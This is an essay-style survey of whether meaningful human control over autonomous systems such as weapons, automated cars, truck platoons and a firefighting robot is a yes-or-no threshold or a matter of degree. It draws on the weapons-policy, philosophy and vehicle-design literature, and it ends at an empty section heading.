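# Whether meaningful human control comes in degrees, and how much of it is enough

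## What meaningful human control is, and what it means for it to come in degrees

People have meaningful human control over an autonomous system when they control it well enough to be properly responsible for what it does. The term began in the debate over autonomous weapons, and engineers, philosophers and lawyers now also apply it to automated cars, surgical robots, diagnostic software and hiring systems. Meaningful human control is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, which are cases where a system does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Suppose a drone selects its own target and kills civilians. The programmers did not pick the target, the commander could not have known that the software would pick it, and blaming the drone makes no sense.

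Most of the difficulty lies in the words "good enough", which suggest that control comes in amounts and that some amount is sufficient. Writers disagree about whether there is such an amount, whether it is the same in every situation, and how to find it.

### From weapons to cars, clinics and hiring

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Governments had used similar language a little earlier. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the first official reference to human control was arguably a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense, which requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

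British ministers promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 replied that even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human who sets some parameters of its mission, and that this alone is clearly too little. It set out three minimum requirements for human control in every individual attack. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

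In November of the same year, Article 36 gave delegates to treaty talks in Geneva a briefing, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). Article 36 asked in it at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful, which assumes that control comes in degrees and that there is a threshold. In the main example, a commander chooses an area and fires a sensor-fused weapon, which strikes the first object there whose heat signature, say, matches its programming. How much control the commander has depends on the size of the area and the length of the search, both of which can vary by any amount. At the low end, Article 36 put a person who is in the loop but lacks meaningful control, because they press a fire button every time a light comes on and know nothing else.

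Article 36 drew no exact line between those cases. It conceded that its list of key elements gave no immediate answer about how much control is sufficient (Article 36, 2016). In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), it called "meaningful" a placeholder that could be replaced by "adequate", "necessary" or "sufficient", though "sufficient" implies a minimum requirement.

The phrase spread quickly and lost some precision. People began to leave off "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that it was no longer clear whether humans had to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The term then came into use outside the military. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) could already cite work on automated cars, truck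 convoys, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and content moderation. They added a hiring case, in which software scores recorded job interviews and passes on every applicant above a mark the employer has chosen.

In medicine, at least, writers have often used the term "meaningful human control" without defining it. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, reviewed 42 health-related records that used the term, more than 80 per cent of them from 2019 or later. Twenty-eight of the 42 discussed it in only one or two paragraphs, and many did not explain what it meant. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition.

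### Tracking and tracing

Most later work builds on a philosophical account from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The account extends guidance control, a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions, to actions that people carry out through machines, and sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. Good results are therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error on new photographs, but did so by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. It would have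 labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The relevant people may be designers or legislators, and need not include the system's operator. For example, an automated car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities even where its driver has their own interpretation of them.

Tracing is the condition that one can trace the system's behaviour to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk at the moment of the crash to control anything, and is still to blame, because the blame goes back to an earlier decision to drink before driving. (If somebody slipped a drug into the driver's tea, it goes back to somebody else.)

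Many people are involved in what a machine does, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require one person to have both kinds of understanding. In their example of a failure, a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Each group has only one of the two kinds of understanding that tracing requires, so there is a responsibility gap even though nobody meant any harm.

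On the 2018 account, tracking and tracing are both necessary for meaningful human control, much as fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run but does not guarantee that the engine will start. A system that fails either condition is therefore not under meaningful human control, but meeting both does not strictly guarantee that it is.

If the two conditions for meaningful human control are only necessary, a system that fully meets both might still lack something else that control requires. This is easy to overlook. A record on drones in healthcare, quoted by Hille and colleagues, presents meeting the two conditions as reasonable assurance of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves come close to treating the conditions as sufficient. They describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for an unlawful attack, and they argue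 that the weapon may still be under meaningful human control because the case meets both conditions. On their view, such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

### A car that its driver must supervise

A car at Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE steers and keeps its speed by itself, but the driver is expected to watch the road the whole time and take over when something goes wrong. The driver does much less of the driving but remains responsible for it. Most driving automation on sale today operates at this level, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026).

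The car may also fail without warning. George and colleagues built such a failure into a driving simulator. The car overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The system had supposedly failed to detect a motorcyclist, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver steered away in time.

Tracking requires a car like this to obey the rules of the road and go where the driver wants to go. It also covers smaller matters. In an example from *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), if the driver has a reason to want a smooth lane change, the car should change lanes smoothly by the driver's standards. Tracing requires someone, most obviously the driver, who knows what the car can and cannot do and that others may hold them to account for its behavior.

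But the gap between programmers and commanders could easily arise here too. The engineers might know that the cameras sometimes miss motorcycles in low sun, and assume that the driver is responsible for handling that. The driver might accept that responsibility but believe that the cameras miss nothing.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Nearly everything that bears on control in this car comes in degrees. The driver watches the road for some share of the journey, she understands the automation well or badly, and the automation responds to a wider or narrower range of reasons. As drink-driving law shows, it does not follow that control itself must be a matter of degree, or that no real line separates meaningful from meaningless control.

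The concentration of alcohol in a driver's blood varies continuously, but the law still sets a limit. In December 2014 Scotland lowered its limit from 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood to 50. A driver with 65 milligrams was as drunk after the change as before it, but she was now committing an offence. Many European countries also set a lower limit for new or professional drivers, so the same reading can be lawful for one driver and unlawful for another.

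In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls called yes-or-no properties of this kind range properties. A thing has a range property if it falls anywhere within a certain range of another property that varies by degree. In his example, the points inside a circle lie at different distances from its centre, but all are equally inside it. Being over the drink-drive limit is a range property, and being under meaningful human control might be one too. If so, one car could track its driver's reasons much better than another, even though both were equally under meaningful human control.

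That leaves four questions to keep apart:

1. Does the underlying quantity (responsiveness to reasons, say, or the driver's understanding) vary by degree?
2. Does any line on that quantity matter, morally or legally?
3. Where does the line lie?
4. If there are several conditions, how do they combine?

Answering one of these questions seldom settles another. Someone could accept that tracking varies by degree but deny that any line along the way matters, just as one might think each extra milligram of alcohol is simply a little worse than the last. Someone else could be sure that a line matters without knowing where it is. Legal and moral lines can also differ. A legislature may pick 50 milligrams largely because police and courts need a number, but a moral line has to mark a real change, which in the case of the car is most likely a change in whether it is fair to blame the driver.

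Alcohol is measured with one number, so there is no question of how to combine conditions. That question does arise for a car that tracks well but whose driver understands little of it. The good tracking may make up for the poor understanding, or the weaker condition alone may determine how much control there is. Measuring each condition more carefully will not settle which of these is right.

The literature tends to treat these questions together. In its 2017 paper, Article 36 argued that any state which accepts that a certain degree of human control is necessary should also accept that a boundary exists. It then offered a set of tests without clear thresholds and noted that the tests might interact, since a weapon with a broad target description may need a smaller area and a shorter time of operation. So the threshold for one test depends on the result of another, and nobody can answer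 the third question on the list without some answer to the fourth.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a system under meaningful human control has four properties: an explicit domain of morally acceptable operation, compatible human and machine representations of the situation, people with the ability and authority to act on their responsibility, and links from the machine's actions to people aware of that responsibility. They say that each property comes in degrees. A system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, and improving any of them brings "more meaningful human control". They leave the question of how much of each is sufficient to case-by-case analysis.

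Each of these claims is reasonable on its own. But drawing the line at complete absence sets a very low standard, because a driver who glances up once every ten minutes has not completely lost the ability to intervene. The phrase "more meaningful human control" is also ambiguous. It can mean a greater amount of control or control that is closer to being meaningful.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already used both ways of talking in their 2018 paper, so later writers with almost any view on degrees can quote it. In the paper, a system either is or is not under meaningful human control, but good design can also "enhance" that control. They allow that in practice people may need a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond to the world. They also expect the required responsiveness to change with the setting, so that a service robot in healthcare should respond more to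 a user's distress than one in a shop.

### Whether, and how far

Whether the car is under meaningful human control and how far it is under such control are different questions. The first calls for a verdict. A court needs one to decide whether to blame the driver for hitting the motorcyclist, and an authority needs one to decide whether to allow the car on the road. A verdict requires a threshold, and whoever gives the verdict should be able to explain why the threshold is where it is. The second question calls for a place on a scale, or at least a ranking. An engineer choosing between two steering systems can use a ranking without any threshold.

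George and colleagues compared two such steering systems in their simulator. In one, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation lets go completely once the driver turns the wheel hard enough, and gradually takes over again when the driver has eased off for more than a second. A comparison can show that drivers have more control with one system than with the other, but not that either gives them enough. To work that out, we need to know how much control each system gives and how much is enough. Knowing only that both systems give enough control doesn't help in choosing between them, because it doesn't tell us how much each one gives.

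George and colleagues treat meaningful human control both as something a system either has or lacks and as a matter of degree. They call it a necessary first step to evaluate whether an existing system satisfies the conditions for such control, but their research question is to what extent drivers experience it. One item in their questionnaire combines the two, asking drivers to rate from 1 to 10 the statement that they felt they had "sufficient control" over the car, even though control is either sufficient or not. A driver who answers 6 may mean that her control fell a little short, that it was enough with some to spare, or that she thinks it was enough but isn't sure.

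Writers take three positions on meaningful human control. On the threshold view, control is either meaningful or not. On the degree view, meaningful human control is present to a greater or lesser extent, and people should assess how much of it there is. On the context view, control comes in degrees and the level required depends on the task, the setting and the stakes.

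## The view that control is either meaningful or not

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) holds that control is not a binary state. Someone who takes the threshold view can accept this and only needs to add that control stops being meaningful below some amount, and that what matters is which side of that line a system falls on. Most people who argue for such a line write about weapons, where the practical question is which weapons to forbid.

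### Three tests for enough control

In the weapons debate, "meaningful human control" has mainly meant a threshold, the amount of control that people consider necessary. Roff and Moyes (2016) reported this to delegates at treaty talks in Geneva in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They began with two cases that hardly anyone accepts: a machine that applies force under no human control, and a person who merely presses a fire button on cue. Article 36, the organization Moyes runs, had already used the second case in 2013.

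Roff and Moyes's own test has four elements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting. A person must act in time, and it must remain possible to intervene in time. Somebody must be accountable to a certain standard. A weapon needs enough of each element, but Roff and Moyes admit that it may be difficult to specify how much is enough, and they list whether there is a fundamental threshold as an open question.

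They say more firmly that the test applies to each individual attack. Approving a campaign doesn't give a general control over every attack in it, and a weapon must not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. However, the law doesn't settle how far apart the targets of a single attack may be, or how long an attack may last.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, worked from weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide. Everything she knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre think that she has meaningful control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on does not. The pilot combines the sensor data with what she knows about the weapon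 and the situation, and judges whether firing is lawful. From cases like this they draw three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have sufficient information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Design, testing and proper training ensure that operators have effective control over the weapon.

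Only the second component contains the word "sufficient", but "informed", "proper" and "effective" serve the same purpose in the other two. The second is the most useful because it specifies what the information has to be sufficient for. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on these weapons, had instead demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown stone.

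Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, argues that the existing law of war supplies a floor. Her floor is a limit on how anyone may define the term, not a minimum amount of control. The law requires attackers to distinguish between lawful and unlawful targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected, and take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Crootof rejects any definition of meaningful human control that conflicts with these three requirements. Her test can therefore rule out a threshold for being too high, but it doesn't establish how low a threshold may be.

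### Why there should be a line at all

One argument for the threshold view starts from what a prohibition has to do.

1. States should prohibit weapons that people cannot control well enough.
2. A prohibition has to sort weapons, or uses of them, into the permitted and the forbidden.
3. A ranking of weapons by amount of control doesn't sort them in this way.
4. So a prohibition needs a line between enough control and too little.

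Human Rights Watch (2020) reasons this way when it calls for a treaty to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Heyns (2017), writing on human rights, also finds the concept helpful for telling acceptable from unacceptable autonomous targeting. Roff and Moyes add that policy generally needs boundaries, even though every boundary simplifies a complicated reality.

Opponents can deny the first premise. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that the law of armed conflict doesn't explicitly require human control. It requires weapons to comply with existing rules, and if a weapon does, a further requirement seems unnecessary. Roff and Moyes reply that the existing rules can be interpreted loosely. If militaries came to treat a week of strikes across a whole province as one attack, a commander could apply the rules once, at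 the start, while knowing almost nothing about where the weapon would strike. A separate requirement of control over each attack is meant to prevent this.

I think the reply gives states a good reason to draw a line, but it doesn't show that control itself changes at that line. States could choose a convenient point, as legislatures do when they set blood alcohol limits for drivers.

The need for verdicts about blame and punishment supports a second argument.

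1. Anyone who blames or punishes a person for what a weapon did must first decide whether that person was responsible for it.
2. A person is responsible for what a weapon did only if they had enough control over it.
3. So anyone who blames or punishes must decide whether the person had enough control.

Military law already has a yes-or-no test of control. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who fails to prevent or punish crimes by her subordinates is responsible only if she had "effective control" over them. Holding her responsible for people outside her control would be strict liability, or liability without fault. Roff and Moyes suggest that the existing framework could also cover autonomous weapons, as long as the law treats them as tools rather than agents.

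A person can have enough control over a weapon and still not be guilty of a crime when it does something unlawful. Human Rights Watch and IHRC, the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, argued in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) that an obligation to keep such control would avoid the accountability gap. Crootof disagrees, because a well-trained operator might make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon that still seriously violates the law of war. Everyone would know who had been in charge, but international criminal law requires wilful action, and nobody would have acted wilfully. Crootof would deal with such cases through civil liability, under a system she calls "war torts".

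Her example shows that control is not sufficient for punishment. It does not refute the second premise, which is only that control is necessary. It also matters little here that people can be more or less to blame, because a court has to find someone responsible before it can give them a lighter sentence for being less responsible.

The remaining argument concerns the people whom a weapon might hit.

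1. Everyone whom an attack puts at risk has a claim to the protection that human control provides.
2. If assessors use an average or allow trade-offs, a weapon can pass even though some people get almost none of that protection.
3. A minimum that every attack must meet rules this out.
4. So assessors should require a minimum.

Suppose that a commander supervises 99 attacks closely and pays no attention to the hundredth. Her high average level of control does not protect the civilians near the hundredth target. Roff and Moyes find support for a minimum level of control over each attack in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. They infer that a person has to exercise judgement about each attack.

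This argument assumes that more control means more protection, which is often but not always true. Crootof imagines a commander who can send either a precision-guided munition or a bomber with a human pilot. The munition is often better for both sides, because it keeps the attackers at a distance and its accuracy reduces the need for excessive force. A minimum level of control that ruled out the munition would endanger the civilians it was supposed to protect.

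Whether this objection is decisive depends on what control is for. If its purpose is to reduce harm, a minimum that increases harm makes no sense. But Heyns also asks whether robots should have the power of life and death over people, and suggests that giving them this power may violate the right to dignity. Someone who agrees could defend the minimum even where it made attacks less accurate, though they would have to explain why the victims' dignity outweighs the additional deaths.

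### A line on a scale, or a difference in kind

For Roff and Moyes, and for Horowitz and Scharre, control is meaningful once the operator has enough information and the weapon is predictable enough, both of which are matters of degree. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, looks for a difference in kind instead. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from "will-offloading" systems, to which a person hands over the deciding. He considers only will-extending systems to be under meaningful human control.

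A weapon can pass this test even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch. Military writers call such weapons "off-the-loop". Many definitions exclude them. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), for example, defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator has direct oversight and can intervene. Wood replies that if control had to be direct or simultaneous, there would be something inherently wrong with planting anti-tank mines or firing long-range artillery.

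His main example is a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. The people who deploy it can deal with this before launch:

- They can limit the hardware. A weapon with a range of five miles won't attack a city fifty miles away, and they can program it to deactivate itself after an hour.
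- They can choose the place and time. They might keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be in the fields.
- They can set the targeting parameters. They decide which sensors have to agree before it fires, how confident the identification must be, and which markings it must never strike.

Each choice rules out some of what the weapon might otherwise do. By the time of launch, what remains should be close to what the commander wants, such as destroying every armoured vehicle in one grid square. Wood also requires the commander to be competent, which means knowing the weapon's limits and being able to reasonably foresee what it will do. If she knows that it could still mistake a bulldozer for a tank, and it does, he counts the weapon as under her control. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from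 which enemies are shooting, knowing that there might be civilians inside. Wood's argument doesn't cover weapons that continue to learn in the field.

Wood thinks that software that recommends targets to a human analyst often leaves people with less control, although it seems to leave them with more because a person approves every strike. The analyst sees the machine's answer before forming her own view, and may come to trust it more than she trusts herself. If she approves strikes simply by deferring to it, she has offloaded her will. The distinction explains fairly well why the person with the light bulb lacks control and the absent commander may have it, although the first is involved in every shot and the second in none.

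It is less clear that the distinction avoids the need for a scale. Wood says that not all decision-support software is will-offloading, and that design and training greatly affect how people use it. One analyst may reject a third of the recommendations, another 1%, and another none. The commander, too, has to know her weapon "well enough". So we still have to ask how much is enough, but now about the person's judgement and competence. Wood also accepts that control over will-extending systems comes in degrees, because people control a system more tightly the more narrowly they constrain it. Being will-extending looks a lot like a range property, as in the drink-driving example.

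Wood would also disagree with Roff and Moyes about the commander and her grid square. She makes one decision, but the weapon may destroy twenty vehicles in different places. Roff and Moyes would ask whether this is one attack or several, and would require a new human order for each. Wood points out that "attack" in international law can refer to a larger concerted effort. He thinks requiring direct control over individual attacks is a disguised ban, which would also outlaw anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades. They might agree about how much the commander knows and still reach opposite verdicts, because they apply the threshold to different things.

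### Small losses that add up

Suppose a commander has meaningful control over a weapon that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes. If the search lasts one second longer, she surely hasn't lost control. The same goes for the next second and the one after that. But after enough seconds the weapon has been searching for a month, and she has no idea what it will find. If no single second makes the difference, it is hard to see where her control could stop being meaningful. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

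The paradox applies to most useful distinctions, including the one between day and night, and few people reject those distinctions because of it. Crootof describes human control in a similar way, as a range with a wide grey area in the middle. A well-trained and informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does is at one end and clearly has meaningful control, while a person who only presses a button is at the other and clearly doesn't.

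Weapons law already uses vague terms. It forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rules plainly exclude some weapons but leave room for honest disagreement about others. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate, the United States answered that self-destructing or self-deactivating mines are not inherently unlawful. Crootof thinks that a rule against weapons incapable of meaningful control could work the same way, and that states would make it more definite through practice.

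This answers the logical objection, but small losses of control are also a practical problem. Engineers improve weapons gradually, and a reviewer who only compares each version with the last may approve all of them, including one that nobody can control. In a 2017 paper, Article 36 proposed that changes to an accepted weapon should lead to a new review, because it believed that software changes could make a fundamental difference to human control. A new review helps only if the reviewer compares the new version with a fixed standard, which even a vague threshold provides.

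The paradox still arises even if the difference is one of kind. An analyst who checks one fewer recommendation each day will eventually check none, and there may be no particular day on which she began to offload her will.

### Why the line is there and not somewhere else

States could avoid the vagueness by choosing a number, such as a 60-minute limit on a search, but they would then have to explain why 61 minutes is too long. The same difficulty arises in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which scores human control over cyber weapons and requires a score of 0.98 where the targets are wholly civilian, such as hospitals. The paper describes its threshold as a design choice without an empirical basis, and no court has adopted the figure behind it. Roff and Moyes concede that where any line is drawn will be partly a political choice, and that different parties will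 prefer lines that suit their interests.

The exact position of a line can be arbitrary even when there are reasons for its approximate position. Scotland could have set its drink-drive limit at 49 or 51 milligrams and little would have changed, but a limit of 500 would have been absurd. Within the reasonable range, people mainly need to agree on one number. The same could be true of search times, if there were evidence about how quickly a commander's information goes out of date.

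Horowitz and Scharre prefer to avoid numbers and warn against arbitrary standards for how much a person must know. They ask instead that the person have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. This explains why there is a threshold but not where it lies. Crootof points out that states that stop arguing about "meaningful" will probably start arguing about "informed decisions" and "sufficient information". She sees some benefit in this vagueness, because states often find it easier to agree on a principle first and work out the details later. Cook, however, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls the standard useless and potentially harmful unless someone refines it.

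Tying the line to lawfulness raises a further difficulty. Trabucco argues that the law already requires commanders to have the information Article 36 asks for, so asking for it again adds nothing. Horowitz and Scharre could accept this, since they leave open whether meaningful human control is a new rule or a way to make sure people follow the old ones. Supporters of a ban cannot accept it so easily. If a weapon fails the test only when people cannot use it lawfully, a ban on weapons that fail would forbid little that isn't already illegal. A line that forbids more needs another justification, such as dignity or the danger that people will stretch legal terms.

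### Doing only the minimum

If two weapons both pass a yes-or-no test of meaningful control, the result gives a manufacturer no reason to build the one that keeps its commander better informed. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that the desire for a battlefield advantage could lead militaries to build weapons that diminish human control, and Trabucco notes that an autonomous weapon loses much of its advantage if a person has to authorise every strike. One plausible prediction is that these incentives might lead militaries to treat the minimum required control as a target.

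Supporters of the threshold view can reply that other rules also apply. A commander whose weapon meets the threshold must still take feasible precautions, and Crootof observes that a commander with more control is more likely to be able to take them. So the law can give commanders a reason to keep more control than the threshold requires.

Wood makes a related point about a man who fires a gun blindly into the air. The man cannot control exactly where the bullets land, but he has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally. In another example, Wood imagines that he forgets to turn up the thermostat before a visit from a colleague who may fall ill in a cold room. He has control over the thermostat, and he has failed in his duty to his colleague. In both cases, the person is answerable for a bad result because he has control.

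How well this reply works depends on the other rules. If they require little, a manufacturer or commander can still stop at the minimum level of control. If they require more, someone has to work out whether the commander could feasibly have had better information or a shorter search, which means comparing amounts of control above that minimum.

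## The view that meaningful human control is a matter of degree

Many people who hold the degree view work on vehicles, and they often have to choose between designs that would all pass, or all fail, a yes-or-no test of control. Several are at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where engineers and philosophers have tried since at least 2018 to turn tracking and tracing into something designers can use. They want to know how much meaningful human control a system is under and how to increase it.

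### From conditions to criteria

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) discusses dual-mode cars, which a person can either drive or hand over to an autopilot. The 2018 account had presented tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio regard that account as a description of the ideal. For practical purposes, they prefer to treat tracking and tracing as criteria that designers can use to assess "the extent to which meaningful human control is reached—and reachable". They call this change "subtle but substantial".

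Suppose a car responds to speed limits, traffic lights and its driver's choice of route, but not to a police officer who waves traffic to one side. If tracking is a condition, we have to decide whether this one failure means the car doesn't track the relevant reasons. If tracking is a criterion, we can say the car tracks most of them and would track more if it recognised the officer.

The words "reached" and "reachable" also refer to different amounts of control. One manufacturer's car may respond to few reasons because the company saved money on software, while another's may do so because nobody yet knows how to do better. The two cars could be under equally little control today, but only the first manufacturer could easily increase it.

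Engineers already had a graded notion of control. In 1985 the traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (when to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's paraphrase, a system is under an agent's control if, and to the extent that, it responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. They find this too weak, because a passenger who merely types in a destination would have some control over the car, even if she had no idea how it carried out her plan. The driving software would also count as a controller, although nobody can hold software responsible for a crash. So a graded notion of control also has to measure something that bears on responsibility.

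Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ask instead that every part of the driving system be "maximally responsive" to reasons. They count drivers, roads, traffic signs and the law as parts of that system. So a car that did all the driving itself could be under more human control than today's cars, if it responded better to the intentions of its driver, its designers and the people who make traffic policy.

They acknowledge that designers must establish which reasons of which people are relevant before maximising tracking, and that a vague idea of relevance invites arbitrary choices. A car that never exceeds the speed limit responds well to the reasons of legislators but badly to those of a driver rushing a sick child to hospital. Until someone decides whose reasons count in that situation, there is no answer to whether this car is under more control than one that speeds up.

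### What Calvert and colleagues say comes in degrees

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) state the degree view most directly in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*. They write that how much human control is possible "at a given time", or how good it is, depends on how far the system meets the two criteria.

Truck platooning, their subject, shows why they added "at a given time". In a platoon, trucks follow one another very closely under automatic control, which saves fuel. To join, a driver pulls up behind the last truck and asks to merge. Once the lead driver accepts, the joining driver can let go of the wheel and pedals, and the software closes the gap to 0.3 seconds. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues point out in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (2018) that the truck ahead now blocks almost her whole view, and the gap leaves her too little time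 to react to a sudden hazard. She is still meant to monitor her truck and take over if necessary. But drivers may need up to 20 seconds to regain a good grasp of the situation, and preparing to take over can take more than 30.

A minute earlier the same woman was steering the same truck. Her training and her knowledge of the system haven't changed, but she now has far less control. Someone who takes the threshold view could also describe this by giving a separate verdict for each moment. The degree view makes it easier to say that her control fell sharply when she joined, and that it would fall less if the gap were wider.

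Control can also change more permanently. In 2021, American regulators investigated Tesla because drivers could play video games on the central screen while the car was moving, and Tesla then locked the games while the car was in motion. In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) discuss this case and think the lock increased control, because a driver with fewer distractions is more likely to keep watching the road. They add that drivers' attention will still wander, because watching a car drive itself is dull.

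In an experiment reported in the same chapter, drivers who had only an operating manual took almost ten times as long to turn their full attention back to driving as those who had been trained for automated cars. A driver may also learn what her car can't do by narrowly avoiding a crash, and she then meets the tracing condition to a greater degree than before. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, notes that the theory of meaningful human control doesn't currently include redundancy, but he thinks designers can increase the degree of control by building in backup systems.

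These examples make it plausible that control can increase, but they don't show by how much. The trained drivers were almost ten times faster, but it would be strange to conclude that they had ten times as much control. To say that one car gives its driver twice as much control as another, we would need a scale with a true zero, like the one for length, or a fraction with a defined numerator and denominator.

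Neither the 2023 chapter nor the 2025 paper defines such a fraction. The chapter does contain a formula, but it is an instruction for designers to bring the reasons built into a car's software as close as they can to human reasons, and to add a safety buffer in case the two still differ. The buffer might be extra time for handing back control, or a request for the driver to confirm a manoeuvre. Calvert's 2025 paper also mentions a model that scores how far each person involved with a car can exert meaningful control over it. A score isn't automatically a ratio either, since a score of four needn't mean twice as much control as a score of two. The examples support only the claim that there can be more or less meaningful control.

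### Nothing is ever fully under control

Even if almost any improvement in training or software can add some control, Suryana (2026) doubts that anyone will reach a maximum. Suryana's Delft doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, comes with ten propositions for debate. The seventh is that the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control" will never be heard. The first is that meaningful human control is not an end-state but a principle that should guide how designers make automated vehicles behave.

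The thesis presents its propositions as "opposable and defendable", so they are claims for debate, not findings. The seventh still fits what Suryana found when he interviewed experts on automated vehicles about everyday situations without a clear right answer, such as overtaking a cyclist. The reasons that mattered to them depended on the context, and several often applied at once. Nobody could list in advance every reason that might matter on a road, so nobody could show that a car responds to all of them.

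But the seventh proposition is about being *fully* under control, which the threshold view does not require. Health inspectors close some restaurant kitchens and leave others open, even though no kitchen is perfectly clean. The first proposition is a greater challenge to the threshold view, because it suggests that designers should never regard the job as finished. Even so, a designer could meet a legal minimum and then keep improving the car.

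Suryana's fourth proposition suggests a problem with always seeking more control. It is that the only way to keep a person feeling responsible during automated driving is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, a company that wanted its drivers to feel as responsible as possible would have to keep them constantly worried. Many of those drivers presumably bought the car for a calmer journey, and a car that keeps them worried responds badly to that reason. More tracing would then mean less tracking, and the company couldn't use the advice to increase control to choose between them.

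### Five experts and a firefighting robot

Researchers have also asked experts whether meaningful human control should have a cut-off. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) studied a robot that works alongside a human. The robot assesses whether a decision is morally sensitive. If it is (for example, whom to rescue first), the robot leaves it to the human. Otherwise, the robot decides. The researchers wanted to know how to measure whether this arrangement keeps the robot under meaningful human control.

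The study used a focus group of five experts, who discussed six provocative statements, and grouped the recurring ideas in their discussion into themes. The experts described control as a spectrum. They saw value in putting a number on tracing, and thought that measures of performance and of how well the human understands the situation could help. But they rejected a cut-off for the number and wanted the highest score possible. They also thought that good outcomes alone don't show how much control there was, because that depends on the reasons behind the outcomes. This is sensible, because a team may save everyone in a building by luck.

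Some of the experts nevertheless named situations in which there would be no meaningful human control at all. This is consistent with a spectrum, which can have a zero, but it makes the rejection of a cut-off less clear than it first seems. If the robot gives its colleague half a second to decide which of two people to rescue, she still has a little influence over the result, because she can press one button or the other. Someone who says that she has no *meaningful* control is applying a threshold, because they are treating a small amount of control as if it were none. To avoid a threshold, the experts would have to reserve the zero for cases where the human has no influence at all.

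Five people are too few to show what experts in general believe. They also heard one another speak, so their answers weren't independent, and statements written to provoke disagreement tend to get it. The thematic analysis also depends on the researchers' judgment about what counts as a theme. Most importantly, even a larger survey couldn't settle whether there is a morally important threshold of control. The study is more useful as a source of reasons and possible measurements than as evidence that the degree view is correct.

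### A measure that really is a ratio

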